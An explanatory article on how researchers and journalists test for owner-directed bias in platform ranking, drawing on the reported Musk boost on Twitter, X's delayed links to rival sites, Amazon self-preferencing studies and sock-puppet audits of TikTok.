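# How outsiders can detect owner bias in social media ranking and moderation

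## How feeds are ranked and moderated, and where an owner can step in

Social media platforms hold far more posts than anyone could read, so each large platform runs a recommender system, the software that selects and orders the posts each user sees. Automated classifiers and human reviewers also moderate posts by removing them, putting them behind warnings or reducing how many people see them. Outsiders cannot inspect most of these systems. Whoever controls the company can change them, and could use them to promote a person, a cause or a business against the platform's own published rules. Researchers, journalists and regulators have developed ways to test for that, mostly without the company's help.

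The best-known allegation of this kind concerns Elon Musk, who bought Twitter in October 2022 and later renamed it X. On 12 February 2023, the day of the Super Bowl, Musk and US President Joe Biden both posted in support of the Philadelphia Eagles. Biden's post received nearly 29 million impressions (times a post is displayed on a screen). Musk's received just over 9.1 million before he deleted it. Two days after the game, the technology newsletter Platformer published the fullest account of what happened next, *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system*, based on internal documents and interviews with people familiar with the events.

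Musk flew back to the San Francisco Bay Area that night to demand answers. At 2:36 on Monday morning James Musk, a cousin who worked at Twitter, asked on the company's chat system for anyone who could write software to help with "an issue with engagement across the platform". About 80 people worked on it, and Musk's deputies had told the engineers they would lose their jobs if the issue persisted. The engineers had several hypotheses. Huge numbers of users had blocked or muted Musk in recent months, which would lower his reach without any action by Twitter. Interest in him might also have fallen, and Musk had recently fired an engineer who told him that it had. A technical fault was possible too, because by some internal estimates his posts appeared only about half as often as some engineers thought they should.

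By Monday afternoon, Platformer reported, engineers had deployed a fix without settling any of these questions. The new code let Musk's posts skip the filters that normally select the best content, and it multiplied their ranking scores by 1,000. Staff called this a "power user multiplier", and it applied only to Musk. The code also exempted him from the rules that stop a single account from flooding the feed. People who opened the app found a dozen or more of his posts and replies, whether or not they followed him. After an uproar, Musk promised "adjustments". The newsletter's sources said that the company lowered the multiplier but still boosted his posts.

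Musk denied the report on 17 February. *Elon Musk says Twitter will sue a ‘disgruntled employee’* (Mollman, 2023) quotes posts in which he called the article "bogus", attributed it to a departing employee and promised legal action. He wrote that his likes and views over six months, "especially as a ratio of followers", showed no boost above normal levels. He did say that a bug, since fixed, had briefly given replies the same prominence as ordinary posts. Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton, who wrote the article, stood by their reporting.

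Musk's denial does not quite address Platformer's claim that engineers added a factor to the code for his account. He responded by describing the results, and gave no figures. Both accounts could be true, because a boost applied to an account with unusually low reach might bring it back to roughly normal. The bug is a stronger alternative explanation, since it would explain why Musk's replies filled people's feeds. But a fault in the handling of replies should have lifted everyone who replies a lot, and users complained about Musk in particular, although they would also have noticed an account with nearly 129 million followers first. Platformer's report is more convincing than the denial, mainly because it describes a specific mechanism and draws on documents as well as interviews, but its sources are anonymous.

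### How a post reaches a feed

All this happened in "For You", one of Twitter's two feeds. According to Fortune (2023), the "For You" tab at the time showed posts based on a user's interests, including posts from accounts the user did not follow, while the "Following" tab showed only posts from followed accounts, newest first. "For You" is a ranked feed, because the recommender system chooses and orders its posts. "Following" was chronological, so it had no ranking scores for a multiplier to change.

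The big platforms build their ranked feeds in much the same way, according to *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022), an account pieced together from company blogs, papers by platform employees and leaked documents. Suppose a local reporter posts a short video about a bus strike, and a commuter who does not follow the reporter opens the app.

Automated moderation comes first. Classifiers check the video for spam, nudity and other unwanted categories, and either remove it from the pool or flag it for a lower ranking later. The system then retrieves candidates, because scoring every post for every user would take too much computation. Posts it doesn't retrieve are never scored. Twitter explained in 2023 that it cut hundreds of millions of posts down to about 1,500 per request, on average half from followed accounts and half from strangers. X (2026) uses a similarity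 search for the strangers' half: one model turns the user's history into a list of numbers, another does the same for each post, and the system picks the posts whose numbers match best. If the commuter has been liking posts about public transport, the strike video has a good chance of being picked.

Simple filters then drop duplicates, old posts, posts the commuter has already seen and anything from blocked or muted accounts. What remains goes to a model that has learned from past behaviour to predict what this user will do with each post: the probability of a like, a reply, a repost or a report, and how long the user will watch. The system combines the predictions into a single number. Simplified a little, the formula is

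score = m × (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ + b)

Each p is a prediction, such as the probability of a reply or the expected seconds of watching, and each w is the weight the company gives that action. Reports and blocks get negative weights. The term b covers boosts and penalties that are not predictions, such as a penalty for a post the moderation stage flagged as low quality. The multiplier m covers adjustments made after the sum and is 1 for an ordinary post.

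After scoring posts, most platforms spread out those by the same author or on the same subject, and X runs a final check for spam, violence and the like. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a reading of the code that X published in August 2026, X starts with a few thousand candidate posts and selects 50, so that it can still show 35 if up to 15 fail the final checks.

This example uses invented weights to show how much the multiplier matters. A like has a weight of 1, a reply 10 and each second of watching 0.01. The example leaves out all other adjustments.

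| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Seconds watched | Weighted sum | Multiplier | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporter's strike video | 0.10 | 0.02 | 10 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Friend's holiday clip | 0.20 | 0.01 | 5 | 0.35 | 1 | 0.35 |
| Platform owner's clip | 0.05 | 0.01 | 5 | 0.20 | 3 | 0.60 |

Without the multiplier, the owner's clip comes last. A multiplier of 1.8 lifts it to second place (0.36), and anything above 2 puts it first. Multipliers of 3 and 1,000 produce the same order in this feed, but 1,000 also puts the clip above the strike video for users who have almost no interest in the owner, as long as their weighted sum for the clip is above 0.0004.

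Multiplying a post's score does not necessarily multiply its audience by the same factor. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan made this point for the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2023, about Twitter's boost for paying subscribers. The code multiplied their scores by two to four, but their reach could have grown by less or more than that, depending on the user and the post, because what people see changes how they engage, and their engagement feeds back into the ranking. The factor of 1,000 in Platformer's report therefore does not mean that views rose a thousandfold.

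### Where an owner can step in

An account multiplier is the crudest tool and probably the easiest to recognise. An owner can intervene in at least seven places, and most of the others do not require naming an account in the code.

- Account multipliers raise or lower everything that a chosen account or class of accounts posts. The subscriber boost was a multiplier for a class: Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, put it at 4 for users who followed the subscriber and 2 for users who did not, and found that the 2025 version of the code no longer applies it.
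- Weights decide which reactions count. In August 2026 X gave a like a weight of 0.5, a reply about 5 and copying a post's link about 20, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*. An owner whose allies provoke a lot of replies could help them by raising the reply weight, and the change would look neutral on paper.
- Training goals determine what the model learns to predict and what the company counts as success. YouTube gives priority to watch time, for example. In October 2026 Musk personally announced two changes that would make X rely less on likes, reposts and replies, as Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reported. Nothing about that is improper in itself, but it shows how directly an owner can set the goals.
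- Topic filters act on labels that a classifier attaches to posts. Whoever defines the label decides what it catches. X uses its language model, Grok, to label posts as "spam" or "low quality", and Bekavac and Mayer found no definition of either in the code they examined.
- Demotion reduces how many people see a post or account without removing it. When the platform does not tell the user, people call it shadow banning. Narayanan warned in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that platforms increasingly treat borderline posts this way instead of taking them down.
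- Link handling covers penalties, warnings and blocks for posts that point to particular websites. Old files in X's repository still refer to filters against "competitor" accounts and web addresses, although Bekavac and Mayer found that the 2025 feed does not use them.
- Exemptions from enforcement leave the rules in place for everyone else. X's current rule against flooding, as *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes it, cuts an author's second post in a feed to 62.5% of its score and the third to 43.75%, with a floor of 25%. An exempt account would keep the full score on every post.

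An owner can combine these tools. According to Platformer, Musk's posts got a multiplier and two exemptions at once, which would explain why people saw so many of his posts, not just one at the top.

### What counts as owner-directed bias

Owner-directed bias is ranking or moderation that serves the interests of whoever controls the platform and departs from its stated policy. Stated policy is what the company tells the public about how it ranks and moderates, in its terms, help pages, legal disclosures and published code. If a company announced that its owner's posts always come first, putting them first would be unattractive but would not be owner-directed bias. A departure from stated policy that helps nobody in charge is not owner-directed bias either, and is probably a mistake.

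X's boost for mutual followers falls outside the definition too. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *X boosts the posts of users’ mutuals* that X changed its code in July 2026 to favour posts from people who follow each other. The company disclosed the change, and it applies to everyone. The old subscriber boost is a harder case. Twitter's sales page promised subscribers priority for their replies but did not mention their ordinary posts, so the wider boost went beyond stated policy until the company published the code at the end of March 2023. The boost was then public, but only people who could read Scala could understand the code.

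Vague policies make bias hard to establish. Twitter wrote in 2023 that it aimed to deliver "the best of what's happening in the world", and hardly any ranking would contradict that. X made a more specific claim in 2026, when it wrote that it had removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics" from the system. A hand-set multiplier for one account would be hard to reconcile with that claim, though X could say it was one of the heuristics it kept.

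Owner bias can serve four kinds of interest, and identifying the suspected one helps outsiders decide which posts to examine. An owner may want a bigger audience for their own posts, as in the Super Bowl case, so those are the ones to check. The interest may be political. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published* notes accusations that Musk has raised the reach of accounts close to his views and restricted opposing ones, and that many conservatives made the reverse complaint when Jack Dorsey ran Twitter. A business interest would show up in how the platform treats rivals, critics of the company or links that take users elsewhere. The interest may also be that of a state that owns the company or has power over its managers, a suspicion that ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, has faced for years. In that case, the posts to check are about subjects that matter to the government,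 in which the company's executives may have no personal stake.

### Other explanations for the same pattern

A feed can become lopsided without any of this, probably most often because it is ranked for engagement. Companies tune feeds for session length, engagement and return visits because they sell the resulting attention to advertisers, as another Knight First Amendment Institute essay explains, and some kinds of post produce more engagement than others. A study of 715 American users of X, summarised in the French news site 24matins' *X pousse les contenus qui provoquent la colère* (2026), found that the ranking promotes posts that make people angry, and that the effect is stronger for Democrats. The difference between the parties could be political, but it could equally arise if Democrats reply more to posts that enrage them, since replies raise a post's visibility. Before Musk bought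 Twitter, the company's own researchers found that its algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the left in six of seven countries. A rightward tilt on X today is therefore weak evidence of bias by Musk unless it has grown or changed under him in ways that engagement cannot explain.

Stated policy distinguishes engagement-driven skew from skew that serves a business interest, though the two can seem similar because both benefit the owner financially. Platforms say openly that they rank by predicted engagement, but not that they hold back a competitor's links.

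Users also shape what they see by following, blocking and muting accounts, and their habits train the ranking model. Twitter's engineers considered whether users' behavior explained Musk's falling numbers, and a politician whose supporters leave a platform will lose reach there whatever the owner wants. A bug, by contrast, tends to affect every account with the same technical property, as the reply bug should have done, and to end when engineers fix it. But a company can be slow to fix an error that happens to suit its owner, and outsiders will find this very hard to distinguish from deliberate bias.

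Government pressure leads a company to make deliberate changes that its owner may not have wanted. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports that X's published code includes a filter for Brazil's 2026 elections that keeps certain posts out of recommendations, and that a comment in the code quotes the statute behind it. A researcher who saw only that political posts were vanishing from recommendations shortly before a vote might well suspect the owner. The law is a better explanation if the change applies only in that country and treats all parties alike. That explanation is weaker if the company readily obeys such laws for governments its owner likes and fights them elsewhere, because the owner is then choosing when to comply.

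## Turning a suspicion into a claim that can be tested

So many things can skew a feed that a researcher who starts with the data will usually find some pattern that favors the owner. It is safer to first write down the claim and the results that would count against it. X's slow links in August 2023 are a convenient example because the suspicion was simple and anyone could check it with a timer.

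Every link posted on X goes through the company's link shortener, t.co, which sends the browser on to the destination. Early on 15 August, a user of the technology forum Hacker News pointed out that this step was unusually slow for some websites. The Washington Post ran tests the same day, and its article *Elon Musk’s X* reports that links to the New York Times, Reuters, Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Bluesky and Substack took about five seconds to open. Links to most other sites, including Fox News, YouTube and Mastodon, took a second or less. Musk had attacked or ridiculed the organisations behind the slow sites. X began to remove the delays hours after the story appeared. Reuters found a similar delay in its own tests, and X confirmed to the agency that it had ended the delay but did not say why it had existed.

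### What to settle before collecting data

The first step is to copy the stated policy word for word, with its date. According to its help page, X runs t.co to let people share long addresses, to count clicks and to protect users from malicious sites. Twitter's *Our approach to blocking links* lists malware, phishing and spam among the links that the company may restrict, and describes warnings and blocks as its tools. Neither page covers slowing down a competitor. The date matters because policies change. *X Product Head Nikita Bier Confirms Link Penalty Removed* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Musk and Bier said in July 2026 that X had stopped penalising posts with links more than a year earlier. That penalty concerned ranking rather than t.co, but evidence of it in today's feed would contradict that statement, while evidence from 2023 would not.

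The next step is to specify the owner's interest, which is easy to leave vague. Musk could have wanted to keep X's users away from rival networks for business reasons, or to punish critics for personal ones. A business motive predicts delays for Bluesky, Threads and Mastodon but not Reuters, while a personal grudge predicts delays for Reuters and the New York Times as well. A good prediction also includes the sites that should load normally, because a theory that fits any list of slow sites can't be tested.

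The August results fit a mixture of the two versions, except for Mastodon. It was a rival, and in December 2022 Twitter had suspended its official account and marked its website as unsafe, yet its links opened at normal speed. Perhaps that is because Mastodon runs on many separate servers with their own addresses, so a short list of domains would miss most of it. This explanation is plausible, but nobody proposed it before seeing the result, so it would need its own test.

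The researcher then needs a comparison group of accounts, links or posts that are like the suspected ones except that the owner has no known interest in them. A random sample of other websites is enough to show that the suspected sites are unusual, but not why, since Facebook differs from a random charity's website in many ways besides competing with X. To find out why, the researcher needs comparison sites that closely resemble the suspected ones, as YouTube resembles Facebook in size and traffic. The best comparison is of a single item under different conditions, such as the same web address sent through two link shorteners, because the destination stays the same. Comparing an account with its own past applies the same idea, but it has complications that are better discussed with public engagement figures.

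Last, the researcher lists the innocent explanations and, beside each one, an observation that would rule it out. If the planned test could not produce that observation, the researcher can change the plan before running it.

### From a disparity to an intention

An accusation of owner-directed bias contains six claims, and each can fail even if all the earlier ones are true.

1. A disparity exists. This needs repeated measurements of the suspected items and the comparison group, made in the same way and at the same times.
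2. The platform's system causes it. This needs a test that holds everything else constant, such as identical test accounts or the same link by two routes.
3. Engagement does not explain it. This needs data on how users respond to the items, or a setting in which their responses play no part.
4. It follows the owner's interests. This needs a prediction made in advance that holds across several cases, including the ones that should be unaffected.
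5. It contradicts stated policy. This needs the text in force at the time, and a text specific enough to contradict.
6. Someone intended it. This needs documents, code or testimony from inside the company, which outside measurements can support but seldom replace.

A researcher who is 90% sure of each claim in the chain, given the ones before it, should be only about 53% sure of all six (0.9⁶). In many public arguments about platform bias, the two sides skip from the first claim to the last, then argue about the owner's character when they could be checking the third claim.

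### The test of X's links

In September 2023 The Markup, a nonprofit newsroom, tested again whether X was slowing links to certain sites. Its reporters listed 20 domains they thought X was most likely to slow: sites that earlier reports had named, sites that X had banned or blocked, and sites that Musk had criticised. The list included the New York Times, Reuters, the link service Linktree and sites on the rival networks Mastodon and Nostr. The reporters drew a control group at random from 1,924 domains belonging to news organisations, nonprofits, companies and popular websites.

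For each domain, the reporters searched X for posts that linked to it and randomly sampled up to four links from the results. They then requested the links every hour for four days from computers in New York, Detroit and Los Angeles. They measured the time from the request to t.co until the destination accepted the request, which excluded the time the page took to load.

Links to Bluesky, Facebook, Instagram and Substack took 2,544 milliseconds on average, compared with 39 for links to the other domains. Threads seemed slow as well, but The Markup had not included it in the full test. A 65-fold difference is large enough to be clear without a statistical test. The more useful part of the design is how it deals with innocent explanations.

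| Innocent explanation | Observation that bears on it |
|---|---|
| The four websites responded slowly | Bitly, another link shortener, reached the same sites in under 50 milliseconds |
| t.co was slow in general | Links to the other domains took 39 milliseconds |
| X's servers had a busy spell | The delay was there at every hour for four days |
| A local network had a fault | The delay was the same in all three cities |
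| A safety check held up risky links | The check would have had to single out four of the best-known sites in the test |
| A bug affected certain domains | Timings cannot rule this out |

The timer ran until the destination answered, so a slow Facebook server would have looked exactly like a delay at X. Sending the same addresses through Bitly, a different link shortener, removes that possibility and leaves t.co as the only plausible source of the delay.

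It is harder to dismiss a bug as the explanation. Tsai's *Twitter Delays URLs for Certain Sites* quotes the blogger John Gruber, who in August 2023 thought spite and an accidental bug equally likely, even though the slow sites looked to him like a list of Musk's enemies. X does have bugs that change what people see. MediaPost's *X* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the company fixed a fault in its recommendation algorithm that may have filled feeds with accounts users did not follow. But X knew about the link delay by 15 August 2023, when it removed it for the news sites. The delay was fixed within hours for Reuters but stayed in place for a month for X's competitors, which is hard to call an accident, though an incomplete repair could have had the same result.

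#### How unlikely is the result?

Suppose that some random fault had slowed four domains. How likely is it that they would be exactly these four? The Markup's *investigation twitter throttle*, the notes published with the data, describes the four slow domains and 59 others, which makes 63. The number of ways to choose four domains from 63 is

(63 × 62 × 61 × 60) / (4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 595,665

so the chance is 1 in 595,665. The wording of the notes leaves some doubt about whether the 59 include the other 16 suspects. If they don't, the test covered 79 domains and the chance is about 1 in 1.5 million.

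Both numbers make the evidence look much stronger than it is. The reporters would presumably have drawn much the same conclusion if a different four of their 20 suspects had been slow. Four domains can be chosen from those 20 in 4,845 ways, so the chance that all four slow sites would be suspects is 4,845 in 595,665, or about 1 in 123. With 79 domains, it is about 1 in 310.

Even 1 in 123 overstates the evidence, because the reporters built the list partly from earlier reports of slow links. Boing Boing's *Musk's social media company adds delays on links to sites* (2023) quotes tests by the technology site Ars Technica on 16 August, the day after X restored the news sites. Links to Substack, Bluesky, Facebook, Instagram and Threads still took three to five seconds. All four of the domains that were slow in September were therefore on the list at least partly because somebody had already found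 them slow. If a technical fault had hit those four in August and gone unrepaired, The Markup would have got the same result in September, and the same probability. The calculation rules out only a new coincidence in September, which was never a serious explanation. It also treats the domains as independent, although Facebook and Instagram belong to the same company and might well share a technical problem.

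A better check is whether the pattern holds for sites that nobody had yet reported. The Markup had published a tool that let readers time any t.co link, and in October their tests suggested that links to Patreon, WhatsApp and Messenger were delayed. The Markup's *Twitter Is Throttling Patreon Links, Creators Say It Undermines Their Livelihood* (2023) describes the follow-up. Reporters made new links to the 25 highest-earning Patreon campaigns and took 25 random recent links each for WhatsApp and Messenger. All the links except six for Messenger had the same delay of about 2.5 seconds. All three services compete with X in some way. Patreon is a competitor because X wants creators to earn their money on X.

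These findings are stronger evidence than the original four because readers could try any site they liked. But they probably started with likely targets, and it would help to know how many other sites they tried and found normal. In the follow-up, every new Patreon link was slow but dozens of older ones were not, so a fair test should compare suspected and control links of about the same age.

The evidence for the first two claims in the chain is about as good as outsiders can get. The third is barely an issue, because a redirect involves no ranking and a link's popularity gives X no reason to make people wait. The evidence for the fourth is strong, except for Mastodon. The fifth is a little weaker than it looks. X's stated reasons for t.co don't include slowing down rivals, but the help page never promised that all links would open equally fast. As for intention, X did not answer The Markup's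 questions. The Hacker News user dated the first slow New York Times links to 4 August, the day Musk attacked the paper over its coverage of South Africa, but Reuters could not establish when the delays began and had no evidence that the two events were connected.

### A harder case: product search

Nothing about a link justifies delaying it by 2.5 seconds, so any delay aimed at particular sites is suspicious. A high ranking is harder to judge, because some item has to come first and the owner's may be the best one. The best-studied example of this problem is Amazon, which ranks its own brands against those of other companies that sell on its site. Economists call it self-preferencing when a platform favours its own products. A researcher who suspects that an owner's posts rank too high also has to work out where they would rank without favouritism.

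Amazon told Congress in 2019 that its search results take no account of whether Amazon owns a brand, according to The Markup's *Amazon Puts Its Own Brands First Above Better-Rated Products* (2021). *How We Analyzed Amazon’s Treatment of Its “Brands” in Search Results* (2021) describes The Markup's method. On 21 January 2021 the reporters ran 11,342 popular searches without logging in, and kept the 3,492 whose first page included an Amazon brand or a brand sold only on Amazon. Those brands made up 5.8% of the products and took the top spot in 19.5% of the searches. Competing brands made up 76.9% of the products and took the top spot in 20.8%. Advertisers had bought the remaining top spots.

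To see whether quality explained the difference, the reporters took 1,415 pairs of products that ranked first and second and trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict which product ranked first. The model used seven pieces of information, including star ratings, the number of reviews, who shipped the product, whether it was Amazon's and, as a check, a random number. Its accuracy was 73.2% with all seven and fell to 63.5% when the reporters left out whether the product was Amazon's. Leaving out any other piece of information made much less difference.

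This is good evidence of a disparity but weaker evidence of favouritism, for two reasons. First, the reporters left out price because package sizes varied too much to compare, and a low price could explain a high rank. Second, the size of the finding depends heavily on what counts as a search result. Amazon denied favouring its brands and said that listings marked "featured from our brands" were "merchandising placements", separate from search results. These listings accounted for 84% of the top spots that went to Amazon's brands. Without them, Amazon would have kept the top spot in only about 3% of searches, plus any in which another of its products moved up. The Markup had reason to count them, since they sat in the grid labelled as search results in the site's code. But a researcher should decide whether to count such listings before seeing the numbers.

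Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2023), in *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, were able to include price. They recruited 184 frequent Amazon shoppers, whose browsers recorded 228,281 results from 3,019 real searches. The economists then fitted an equation of this form:

position = α × (Amazon brand) + β × (sponsored) + γ × (other traits) + (effect of the search) + error

Here α is the number of places that the Amazon brand moves a product when everything else in the equation is equal, and a negative number means closer to the top. In a comparison of products within the same search that allowed only for paid placement, α was −6.16. It shrank to −3.84 when the comparison also allowed for price, reviews, delivery, availability and how well the product matched the search. More than a third of the apparent advantage therefore came from things that shoppers like anyway. The remaining advantage was still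 more than half the 6.55 positions gained by paying for a sponsored place.

They also tested whether shoppers simply prefer names they know. They counted a brand as major if two out of three research assistants recognised its name, which produced a list of 86, including Adidas, Heinz and Pampers. These brands had a small advantage of 0.66 positions, which could easily be chance, and Amazon's advantage barely changed. This is a clever comparison because the products are famous but Amazon doesn't own them. But the economists could not see how often people clicked on or bought each product, and they acknowledged that this data might justify Amazon's positions.

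Jürgensmeier and Skiera (2023), in *Measuring Self-Preferencing on Digital Platforms*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They measured each product's share of total visibility in Amazon's unsponsored search results, using about a million searches a day in Germany, France and Britain. When a product has several sellers, Amazon picks one as the default, so they could compare the same product's visibility on days when Amazon was the default seller and days when another company was. They separately compared products from Amazon Basics, the company's best-known house brand, with up to five similar products from other sellers' own brands.

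| Comparison | Before controls | After controls |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon brands and others in the same search (Farronato and colleagues) | 6.16 places higher | 3.84 places higher |
| Amazon or another default seller, French bestsellers (Jürgensmeier and Skiera) | 21.8% more visible | 4.9% more visible |
| Amazon or another default seller, British bestsellers (Jürgensmeier and Skiera) | 38.6% more visible | No clear difference |
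| Amazon Basics and similar products (Jürgensmeier and Skiera) | 9.6% less visible | 46% to 50% less visible |

The French bestsellers were the only one of eight samples in which Amazon had a statistically significant advantage as the default seller.

### Controls that hide bias

The two teams studied different countries and years, and one used real shoppers' searches while the other used anonymous ones, so they could both be right. But Jürgensmeier and Skiera also controlled for sales rank, which the American team did not. There is a reason to control for it, since Amazon openly uses sales to rank products, but a high ranking also produces sales. A former Amazon employee told The Markup that the first three results get 64% of the clicks.

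JT Meng, who once managed house brands at Amazon, told The Markup that when Amazon launched a product of its own, staff copied a competitor's search ranking so that the new product appeared directly below it. They called this "search seeding" and kept it up for six months or longer. When they stopped, the product fell in the rankings, but they hoped it would not fall far. Meng said Amazon no longer allowed the practice by the time he left in 2016. A researcher who compared products with equal sales after the seeding had ended would have found nothing wrong, because the seeding had produced the sales that justified the rank.

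A little algebra makes the problem plain. Say that a product's ranking score is

score = a × (sales) + b × (owned by the platform)

and that past favouritism has added k to the sales of the platform's own products. Their total advantage is b + a × k, but a regression that holds sales constant reports only b. If a is 0.5, k is 40 and the platform has since removed its direct boost, so that b is 0, its products still have a lead of 20 points and the regression reports no bias at all.

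The strange figure for Amazon Basics may have a similar cause. Those products sold better than their rivals and had about 4.5 times as many reviews, so the model predicted that they would be very visible, but they were not. Jürgensmeier and Skiera suggest that Amazon might hold its best-known brand back to avoid looking biased. They also found that Amazon Basics had 2.9 times as much sponsored visibility as its rivals. If the advertisements produced the sales, the model overestimated how much ordinary visibility the products deserved, and "46% to 50% less visible" is weak evidence of how Amazon's search treats them.

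Favouritism in ranking can raise an account's likes, views and follower count, just as it can raise a product's sales. Comparing a boosted account with accounts that now have as many followers therefore hides some of the boost. Safer controls are those the platform could not have influenced, such as a post's length, subject and time of day, or the account's follower count before the suspected favouritism began. But leaving out popularity altogether would make an account that is merely popular look favoured. The honest course is to publish the estimate both with and without the controls that favouritism may have affected. If the two estimates differ a lot, the conclusion depends on how the account became popular.

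Other missing information can push the estimate the other way. Waldfogel (2024) warns that a regression of search rank on product traits may not be convincing evidence of bias, because products can differ in important ways that researchers cannot observe. Finding close matches helps, and there is some evidence that Amazon's brands have them. In *Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice*, Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2025) hid those brands from shoppers, who switched to products that were similar in most of the ways the economists could measure.

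Another approach avoids most of these controls by comparing how items perform once they have been ranked. If two products hold equally good positions and the platform's own product sells less, the platform probably held it to a lower standard. In a feed, the equivalent sign of bias would be that the owner's posts appear as high as other people's but get fewer likes and replies per view. Jürgensmeier and Skiera ran a version of this test on Amazon and again found no self-preferencing. The test requires data on how people respond to an item at each position, which platforms rarely publish. It can also miss favouritism towards an owner with devoted fans, because their likes could make his posts seem to deserve their position even if the system had also pushed those posts on millions of people who did not want them.

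## Running test accounts

Test accounts partly address the problem that a popular owner's posts may deserve their high position. A test account, also called a sock puppet, is one that researchers control and use to record what the platform shows it. If the owner's posts fill the feed of an account that has never followed, liked or searched for him, the account's own behaviour is unlikely to be the reason. Other people's behaviour could still explain it, since a recommender system with no data on a new user will probably show whatever is popular.

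### From a blank phone to a labelled feed

Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, tested whether TikTok treated supporters of the two main American parties alike. Each week for 27 weeks, they created 21 accounts, each on its own phone. The invented users had common American names and were 22 to 24 years old. Before installing TikTok, the team set each phone's GPS position and internet address to New York, Texas or Georgia. They wiped the phones at the end of each week. The uniform setup was meant to ensure that the groups differed only in the traits under study.

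The team then trained the accounts. Democratic accounts watched up to 400 videos from channels that supported Democrats, for a minute each, and Republican accounts did the same with Republican channels. A neutral group, used only in Georgia, skipped this step. The team matched the two sides' channels by followers and likes, so that neither side trained on more popular material. After a one-day pause, the accounts spent six days on the "For You" feed, watching ten videos an hour for up to ten seconds each, while the software logged every video.

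Researchers need to confirm that the training worked before they trust the recordings, because otherwise they could mistake failed training for an even-handed platform. In a pilot for *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections*, Yan and Wu (2026) found that watching partisan videos did not give their accounts a recognisable political profile. They then had the accounts search for partisan channels by name before watching, and checked the recommendations by hand. Of the 20 accounts, 17 passed. Watching alone did work for Ibrahim and colleagues, whose accounts trained on either side received more material from that side than neutral accounts did.

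Suspensions and lost connections ruin many runs. Ibrahim and colleagues attempted 567 and kept 323. Losses can skew the results if one group loses more runs than the other, so the team paired Democratic and Republican accounts from the same state and week and cut each pair's recordings to the same length. They also lowered the minimum number of videos from 500 in their registered plan to 150, because the accounts watched fewer than expected. After 11 November, TikTok stepped up its bot detection and the team had to stop.

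Running fake accounts may also break a platform's terms of service. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that such terms do not necessarily conflict with collecting public data for research. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, cite the American court case Sandvig v. Barr as permission to break the terms for research. That reading is generous, because the case was about criminal liability under computer-fraud law, and a platform can still close the accounts or sue for breach of contract.

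#### Labelling the posts

Whoever runs the test then has to decide which side each post favours. Ibrahim and colleagues used three language models to classify each video's transcript as for or against either party, or neutral, and took the majority label. Three politics students labelled 500 transcripts as a check.

Labelling errors do the most harm when they are more common on one side. Suppose a feed holds 500 Republican and 500 Democratic videos, and the labeller mistakes 10% of the Democratic ones for Republican but only 5% of the Republican ones for Democratic. The labeller will count 525 Republican videos and 475 Democratic ones, a false gap of five percentage points. Errors that are equally common on both sides shrink a real gap instead. A good validation reports the error rate for each side separately, because overall accuracy can hide the difference.

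An audit can also mislead if the videos it can't label differ from those it can. Only 23% of the distinct videos in the TikTok audit had transcripts. To check whether the rest were different, the students watched random samples of 2,000 videos without transcripts from each side's recommendations. Fewer of these were political than of the videos with transcripts, but the balance between the parties among the political ones was not significantly different.

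Much of this trouble disappears when the suspicion concerns the owner's own posts, since the author's name is enough to identify them.

### Twin accounts and the size of the sample

Two test accounts with the same age, location and training will not get the same feed. They load posts at slightly different times, the platform may be running experiments on some users, and one chance recommendation can lead to others like it. Researchers can measure this noise by running pairs of accounts set up identically. If these pairs share 70% of their posts on average, and a Democratic account shares 69% with a Republican one, politics has made hardly any difference to how much their feeds overlap.

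Yan and Wu used this logic on TikTok's comment sections. They compared the comments shown on 65 neutral election videos, first between accounts with the same politics and then between accounts on opposite sides. Nearly all the accounts saw the same comments at the top. The order differed more between the political groups than within them, but only on some videos. Without the comparison within each group, every difference in order would have looked like personalisation.

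Noise also determines how many accounts an audit needs. The platform builds a feed for an account, so videos from one feed resemble each other more than videos from different feeds do. Statisticians measure this resemblance with the within-account correlation, ρ. With m videos per account, the design effect, the factor by which this resemblance deflates the sample, is

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

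If 100 accounts each record 200 videos and the correlation between videos from the same account (ρ) is 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.05 = 10.95. The 20,000 videos then provide as much information as about 1,830 independent ones. The margin of error on a share near 50% is 2.3 percentage points, compared with 0.7 if all the videos were treated as independent.

| Accounts | Videos per account | Total videos | Design effect | Worth in independent videos |
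|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 20,000 | 10.95 | 1,830 |
| 100 | 400 | 40,000 | 20.95 | 1,910 |
| 200 | 200 | 40,000 | 10.95 | 3,650 |
| 400 | 50 | 20,000 | 3.45 | 5,800 |

Doubling the number of accounts doubles the information, but doubling the recording time adds almost nothing. If the correlation between videos shown to the same account is 0.05, 100 accounts can't provide more information than 2,000 independent videos (100 / 0.05), however long they run. The unit of analysis is the account, so an audit of millions of posts collected through a few dozen accounts has a small sample.

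Test accounts run in the same week are exposed to the same news, so Ibrahim and colleagues' regressions allowed for similarities among results from the same week as well as from the same account.

### The Republican skew on TikTok

Republican accounts received about 11.5% more material from their own side than Democratic accounts did from theirs, and Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more from the opposing side than Republican accounts did. The skew appeared in all three states. The team put it at about 0.2 on a scale from −1 (every video favours Democrats) to +1 (every video favours Republicans).

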